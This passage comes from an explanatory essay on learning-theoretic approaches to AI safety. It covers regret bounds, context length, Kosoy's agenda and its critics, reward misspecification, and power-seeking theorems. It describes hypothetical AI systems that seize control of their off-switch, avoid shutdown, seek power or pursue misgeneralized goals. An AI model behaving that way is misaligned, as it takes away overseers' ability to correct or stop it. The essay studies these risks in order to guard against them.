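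If the states come from a known distribution, the agent can predict the next state and choose the best response. Mohri and colleagues state that its expected regret is then at most zero. This is true when the agent is compared with any action fixed in advance, but not quite true when it is compared with the best action in hindsight. In 10,000 fair coin tosses, always guessing the side that turns out to be more common wins, on average, about 40 more times than any predictor does.

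An opponent can exploit this agent because its actions are predictable. If the agent has to guess a bit each round, the opponent can always choose the opposite bit. The agent then never scores, while always guessing the more common bit would have been right at least half the time. Its average regret is therefore at least 1/2 per round.

Randomizing solves the problem if the predictions are suitable. Let U(a) be the expected payoff of action a under the model's prediction. Over T rounds, the agent chooses a with probability proportional to

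exp(√T · U(a)).

With T = 10,000, an agent that expects a 1 with probability 0.51 guesses 1 about 88% of the time. If the model predicts each state roughly according to how often it has occurred so far, the agent behaves much like the classical algorithm Hedge. Its average regret against any opponent is then at most of order (log T + log A)/√T, where A is the number of actions.

Most models don't predict this way, but Mohri and colleagues show how to modify any model whose context covers the whole history. The modified model tracks the regret that its predictions would have caused. If this exceeds Hedge's regret by more than a certain allowance, the model predicts from frequencies for the rest of the game. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and one choice of settings, the allowance is about 0.13 per round by the end. The original and modified models' distributions over whole sequences then differ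 by at most 0.0002 in total variation distance. So a model can predict ordinary data almost perfectly and still have either high or low regret against an opponent.

### The effect of context length

A transformer can read only a limited stretch of text, called its context. Mohri and colleagues prove that some models with a context of L rounds can't be made safe against opponents without substantially changing their predictions, even if L is half the length of the game.

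The proof uses two sources of bits. After any block of L bits, the second source produces the opposite of what the first would. But if the first L bits are random, every later block of that length is equally likely under both sources, so a model given only L bits can't distinguish them. If it predicts the first source well, it is wrong almost every time on the second.

A longer context removes this obstacle, but the guarantee improves slowly as the context grows. For a game of a million rounds, the paper's formula with one choice of settings limits average regret to 0.47 if the context is 1,000 rounds longer than the original, and to 0.16 if it is 10,000 rounds longer. By comparison, guessing bits at random keeps expected regret at or below 0.5.

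In the worst case, no agent with a context of L rounds can get its average regret below order 1/√L. For a fixed L, total regret therefore grows linearly with the length of the game. Language models use many tokens per round, so Gemma's context of 8,192 tokens limited Park and colleagues to 50 rounds, for which 1/√L is about 0.14.

Mohri and colleagues prove that four extra layers are enough for a transformer to approximate their method for unlimited context. They also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which a 1 had probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. The network trained to be robust had an average regret of about −0.16 on these sequences. The regret is negative because a good predictor changes its guess halfway, but the benchmark can't. The network's regret also became small on the other sources of bits in the test. None of the sources reacted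 to the network's choices, so the experiment didn't include a real adversary.

### Short games and long tasks

Low regret on a bandit shows that a model can use feedback to choose among a few options. In the bandit tests, the model receives a score after every round, and no choice affects the options available later. The tests contain no traps, because a model that settles on the wrong arm can still switch. By contrast, a long, open-ended task such as a software project may give no useful feedback for days, and an early decision can limit everything that follows.

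Nobody can calculate regret on most long tasks, because the best possible result is unknown. The theorems used to infer a world model from low regret apply only if the agent does well on long sequences of goals, and no bandit test measures that.

High regret on a bandit is limited evidence too. A model that explores badly on its own might do well if it can write and run a program that implements UCB. In real tasks, the options' names also often carry true information, which lowers the regret of a model that trusts them.

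Rare failures matter more as tasks get longer. The untrained Qwen model never abandoned the best arm in 64 runs, but this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 4.6%. At a failure rate of 4.6% per choice, a project with twenty independent choices would have about a 61% chance of at least one failure.

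## The dispute over whether learning guarantees repeat the idealization

Nobody has proved a useful regret bound for a large language model. Existing bounds cover simpler learners, and their assumptions rarely hold for deployed networks. Kosoy treats the missing results as work that theorists can still do, but her critics suspect that an ideal learner is as poor a guide to a trained network as an optimal policy is.

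### What a proof would achieve

Kosoy, who compares her aim with cryptography, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a proof would reduce the question of safety to whether its assumptions hold. Without a proof, the case for a design is a series of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. If ten independent steps are each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 60%. A proof with ten equally doubtful assumptions is no more reliable, but its assumptions are explicit, so people know what to check.

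In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that she has doubts about experiments without theory, partly because a trend can continue until a system reaches a phase transition and starts to behave quite differently. Developers may also switch to new algorithms that the old measurements don't cover. Theorists can study an algorithm before anyone builds it, because an algorithm is a mathematical object. Kosoy wants experiments too, but thinks theory has fallen behind in alignment research.

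In the same interview, she described three ways her work could affect real systems. Somebody may develop a theory of deep learning, or at least well-supported conjectures, that researchers can combine with her theory of agents. Researchers may instead use her theory to design new algorithms they understand from the start. Or they may reason by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning did when they modelled it on a simpler algorithm with known guarantees. Only the first would give a guarantee for the kind of network companies use today.

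Theorists have proved that some data are infeasible for any algorithm to learn, even when a network could represent the right answer exactly. Yet networks do well on text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that the world has some general property that makes it learnable, and that this property should have a simple mathematical description. This gives her hope for a theory of deep learning. She speculates that the property has to do with how the world divides into parts and into processes on different scales. Its existence would fit her conjecture that deep reinforcement learning already has vanishing Bayesian regret under some prior that nobody can yet describe.

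### Doubts about the ideal agent

Richard Ngo questioned this kind of hope in his essay *Realism about rationality* (2018). He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum, which a short formula describes, or like the evolutionary fitness of an organism, which depends on many details of its body and surroundings. If it is like fitness, a simple and powerful theory of intelligence may not exist.

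Matolcsi has a related doubt about infra-Bayesianism. He expects real agents to be at best approximations of infra-Bayesian agents, or of Bayesian ones. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal will still give useful insights into the approximations. Matolcsi doubts this and suspects that only the basic idea of Bayesianism, that an agent updates on evidence, will help people understand how an AI thinks. He also finds it plausible that the first AI systems to threaten the world won't be very coherent.

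In an online debate with Kosoy, another researcher gave the example of bridges that collapsed because of resonance, in which small, regular pushes build up into a large swing. Before anyone knew about this danger, an engineer could either prove nothing about a new bridge or prove it safe under false assumptions. The researcher expected the same choice in most proofs about complex environments. Kosoy replied that resonance already appears in the simplest models of vibration. She added that a proof of stability against every force within a certain range of strengths and frequencies would cover resonance even if the engineer had never thought of it. The engineer would still have to choose a realistic range of forces, which is the kind of assumption she wants people to check. She agreed that under time pressure it may be better to combine imperfect models with experiments and informal reasoning.

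Kosoy herself makes a similar criticism of the classical theory. In an interview for Daniel Filan's podcast, she described Bayesian agents as having a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity, because all their hypotheses do. She considers this belief false, so a guarantee that depends on it doesn't reassure her. Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption, but Matolcsi doubts that it weakens it enough.

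Steven Byrnes raises a more specific objection in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. If seizing control of its own off-switch would give an AI system a low score on its objective, then a proof that the system always scores well implies that it won't seize the switch. Byrnes can't point to a flaw in this argument, but he finds it too easy, because every concrete design for advanced AI that he considers seems very hard to make safe in this respect.

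Byrnes suspects that the difficulty will return when theorists try to prove a regret bound. If a type of learner tends to develop goals of its own, and pursuing them lowers its score, then no regret bound holds for that type in general. Theorists could prove one only for learners with some feature that prevents the problem, so they would have to find that feature first. A program that only updates the probabilities in a list of hypotheses has no such goals, but Byrnes doubts that it could invent new concepts as well as a person can. He thinks inventing concepts that well requires a system that tries out thoughts and reinforces the useful ones, and he considers such a system dangerous by default.

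Kosoy's reply to Byrnes includes her conjecture about deep reinforcement learning. She also agreed with a reader who described her method as solving a problem under generous assumptions and then weakening them. Her first theorem about learning from an advisor required the advisor's most likely action to be the best one, while the delegative agent described earlier needs only a sane advisor. Each step makes the assumptions about people more realistic, but Byrnes's objection is about the learner.

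It is also unclear what the decisive theorem would be. In the discussion of *Why Theorems?*, a defence of proofs in alignment research, one reader argued that finding the right statement is probably harder than proving it. The same reader would accept strong evidence in place of a proof, and would be comfortable turning on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. (The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but few mathematicians doubt it.)

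### Approximating an agent that has a guarantee

Suppose theorists prove a good regret bound for an ideal agent, and developers train a network that behaves much like it. The network's regret is then

Reg(network) = Reg(ideal) + (expected reward of ideal − expected reward of network).

The theorem limits only the first term, the ideal agent's regret. A fixed approximation error, however small, makes the network's regret grow linearly. Suppose the ideal agent's regret is √T and the network earns 0.01 less per step. After a million steps, the ideal agent's regret is 1,000 and the network's is 11,000. After 100 million steps, the ideal agent's average regret per step has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0001, while the network's has fallen only from 0.011 to 0.0101.

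This may be acceptable if the error is small and people can measure it. For a bandit, they can run UCB and a language model side by side and compare their rewards. Nobody can run AIXI or an infra-Bayesian agent with a rich prior, so the error is unknown for the agents people most want to approximate.

Some guarantees still allow for errors by design. Byrnes describes a proposal by Kosoy in which an AI helps a person with a long task. The AI predicts what the person might do in the next hour, draws five possible courses of action from this prediction and chooses the one that looks best. If the person's chance of falling into a trap in that hour is at most 1%, the AI's chance is at most 5%, even if it always picks the worst of the five. If prediction error adds up to two percentage points to the chance of a trap in each course of action drawn, the limit rises to 15%, which is much worse but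 still calculable. The method requires a known limit on the AI's prediction error and a person who can estimate their own chance of failure.

Other proofs assume that training reaches an equilibrium, where neither of two competing AI systems can gain by changing its strategy. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses such proofs about debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. The conclusions apply to real systems only if training comes close enough to the equilibrium, and *Learning Theory* asks whether learning theory could help detect when training is stuck elsewhere.

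### One bad step in a thousand

Even an agent that satisfies its regret bound exactly can fail at a critical step. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an average regret of 0.001 over a million steps allows a total loss of 1,000. The agent may lose 0.001 at every step, or it may lose the full reward at 1,000 steps and nothing at the others. Those 1,000 steps may include, for example, the moment when a control system has to shut down an overheating reactor.

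More experience doesn't necessarily help. With regret of √T over T steps, the average regret per step falls to 0.0001 after 100 million steps, but the number of steps at which the agent may lose all the available reward rises to 10,000.

If failures were spread evenly, the agent would have a 0.1% chance of failing at any particular step. But learners tend to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as emergencies. If 1,000 of the million steps are emergencies, an agent that handles every routine step perfectly and every emergency as badly as possible still satisfies the bound.

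Making the reward for a disaster extremely low does not solve this, because a standard regret bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. If a disaster reduces the reward by a million units instead of one, the range and the bound both become a million times larger, so the bound still allows 1,000 disasters.

A regret bound gives more protection when a mistake permanently lowers the agent's reward and the bound counts all the later losses. A disaster halfway through the million steps then adds 500,000 to the regret, so an expected regret of 1,000 limits its probability to 0.2%. This protection disappears near the end, because a disaster in the last 1,000 steps adds at most 1,000. It is also absent from bounds for episodic problems and from guarantees that measure the agent's shortfall relative to what it could achieve from its current state.

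Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Average regret is a reasonable measure in such situations. AISI makes the same distinction, noting that training a system on the situations it meets in use gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors can still occur. In its agenda, AISI calls for an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear even if the world contains traps and lies outside the hypothesis class, and suggests Kosoy's password games as a test. The mentor guarantees described earlier allow for traps but still assume that the world or the mentor belongs to a known class.

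### Regret against which reward?

Regret also depends on a reward function, which developers often learn from people's judgements. An agent can have no regret under the learned reward but high regret under the true one.

Suppose a model can give 10,000 answers to a question, and its training data contain each of them equally often. One answer is dangerous and has a true reward of 0, while the others have a true reward of 0.5. The learned reward is correct except that it assigns 1 to the dangerous answer. Its average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 randomly drawn answers would miss the mistake about 90% of the time. A policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the dangerous answer every time, so its regret under the true reward is 0.5, the highest possible.

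Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which partly helps. In the idealized version from the section on wide networks, the probability of the dangerous answer rises from 0.01% to about 1.5% when the temperature β is 0.1, and to about 69% when β is 0.05.

The average error is a bad measure here because it ignores what optimization will do. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a distance between reward functions that takes this into account. It removes differences that can't affect how a reward function ranks policies, scales each function to a standard size, and then measures how far apart they are. For a single decision with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, subtracting the mean gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and dividing by the vector's length gives about −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Multiplying the original rewards by 0.001 doesn't change this result,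 but multiplying them by −0.001 reverses every sign. The distance between these two multiplied versions is therefore 2, the maximum, although their rewards differ by at most 0.002.

In the example with 10,000 answers, the distance between the learned and the true reward is also 2. The true reward gives every answer the same score except one, which scores lower, and the learned reward reverses this by scoring that answer higher than the rest.

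Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst regret that optimizing the wrong reward can cause. Any other distance with this property equals theirs up to constant factors. The theorem assumes an MDP with finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach. To calculate the distance, researchers must know the true reward and how the environment works. They can therefore use it to test a reward-learning method in an artificial environment, but not to certify a reward learned from people's judgements, because nobody can write down the true reward.

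*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced an earlier distance between reward functions that doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics. The distance gives an upper bound on the regret of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward, and this bound tends to zero as the distance does. Skalse and colleagues object that the result covers only optimal policies, and that the distance gives no upper or lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. Comparing rewards can therefore bring back the assumption that policies are optimal, which regret bounds were meant to avoid.

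More data may not remove the problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a lower bound for every possible learning method when the class of reward models doesn't contain the true reward. In the worst case, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, regret is at least of order

√(Cε) + R · √(C log|F| / N).

Here ε is the approximation error, roughly the average squared error of the best model in the class. R is the highest reward, |F| the number of reward models and N the amount of data. C is roughly how many times more often a policy may choose an answer than that answer appears in the training data. More data shrinks only the second term. If the typical error is 0.01, then ε = 0.0001, and the first term is 0.01 when C = 1, 0.1 when C = 100 and 1 when C = 10,000. A small error in the reward therefore implies small regret only if the data cover the answers the trained policy will choose.

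In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut goes further and argues that no "universally correct" reward function can be designed or learned in advance. He expects an agent in general settings to face situations that differ from its training, and thinks the resulting uncertainty is unavoidable. This is part of his case for agents that notice such situations and act cautiously.

Even a perfect reward function needn't become the network's goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) summarizes an argument from Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward changes the network's weights during training, which doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training. Goal misgeneralization is an example of a network failing to do so.

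A regret bound isn't stated in terms of goals, so Turner's argument doesn't contradict it. As Byrnes describes Kosoy's position, it doesn't matter what the system is trying to do if a theorem guarantees that its outputs are good. For CoinRun, this would require a bound that covers levels with the coin in unusual places, which a network that only learned to run right would not satisfy. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to expect that a proof for the training levels won't extend to others.

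### Weakening optimality without a regret bound

Turner and Tadepalli use a different approach to extend results about optimal policies to trained ones. They replace the assumption of optimality in Turner's earlier paper with *retargetability*, a property that even very bad decision-makers can have.

Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ, such as a reward function, leads to an outcome in the set X. In the paper's Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and B contains two outcomes that require survival, an apple and a cherry. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every θ that makes A more likely than B has n rearrangements that make B more likely than A, and no two such θ share any of these rearrangements. Then, among all the rearrangements of any parameter, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

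Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders.

| Decision procedure | Orders that favour death | Orders that favour survival | Regret per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks the highest with probability 0.6, each other with 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Always dies | 6 | 0 | 0, 5 or 10 |

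The first three, but not the last, are retargetable from death to survival, although two of those three have regret that grows linearly with the number of games. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play rarely finds a reward. In their simplified version of the first move, one of five actions is "down". A player that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other four actions.

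For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process, meaning that changing the reward has to change what the finished policy does. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable because they can find policies for a wider range of rewards. If so, the tendency to keep options open should strengthen as methods improve.

Whether a real training process has this property is an empirical question. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiments, rewarding only the complete quotation couldn't redirect models that initially had almost no chance of producing it. The learner in Turner's appendix that can't find the rare actions has the same limitation.

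As in Turner's earlier theorem, every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. In the Pac-Man example, four of the six orders favour survival, but this doesn't mean a given trained agent has a two-thirds chance of avoiding death. The argument can show that a danger is widespread among possible training targets, but it can't establish that a particular system is safe, as a regret bound can.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) bring training into the argument differently. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They show that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because training leaves the value of many new situations open. The result requires the agent to have a goal and pursue it competently, but the goal need not be the intended one. Turner's essay is a reason to question whether a trained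 network always has such a goal.

### Theory that starts from training

Another approach is to study what gradient descent does instead of choosing a convenient learner. One question in AISI's agenda is whether a few summary quantities could predict the outcome of training, much as physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. According to the agenda, two training runs with identical architectures can end in quite different solutions, such as one that memorizes its data and one that generalizes. If researchers could predict which solution a run is approaching, they could intervene before the run reached it.

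Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers one candidate for such a quantity. The *learning coefficient*, λ, describes how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In a model with two weights and loss w₁² + w₂², lowering the permitted loss by a factor of 100 makes the region of acceptable weights 100 times smaller, and λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is w₁², the region becomes only ten times smaller, and λ = 1/2. A lower λ means that more of the possible changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same.

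With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of, approximately,

n · (average loss) + λ · log n.

Suppose one region has an average loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50. The learner settles in the first region up to about 530,000 examples and in the second after that. A small difference in loss can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour once there is enough data. This is a mathematical version of the phase transitions Kosoy warns about. She told Petillo that researchers in singular learning theory work much more closely with experiments than she does.

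AISI suggests tracking a local version of this coefficient during training and asks whether it can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Such a prediction would not bound how much reward the model might lose. AISI therefore also asks for guarantees that apply to agents on the scale of today's largest models, and for something like Kosoy's frugal universal prior.

Theories of training contain idealizations too. AISI describes a significant gap between typical training runs and theorists' models of them, and wants either an explanation of the neglected details or assurance that they don't matter. Those details include the order of the data, the learning-rate schedule and the noise from training on small batches. In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the policy improves. The formula above assumes Bayesian learning, which takes all possible weights into account at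 once. Gradient descent follows a single path, so a network in the first region might stay there long after 530,000 examples, or never leave it.
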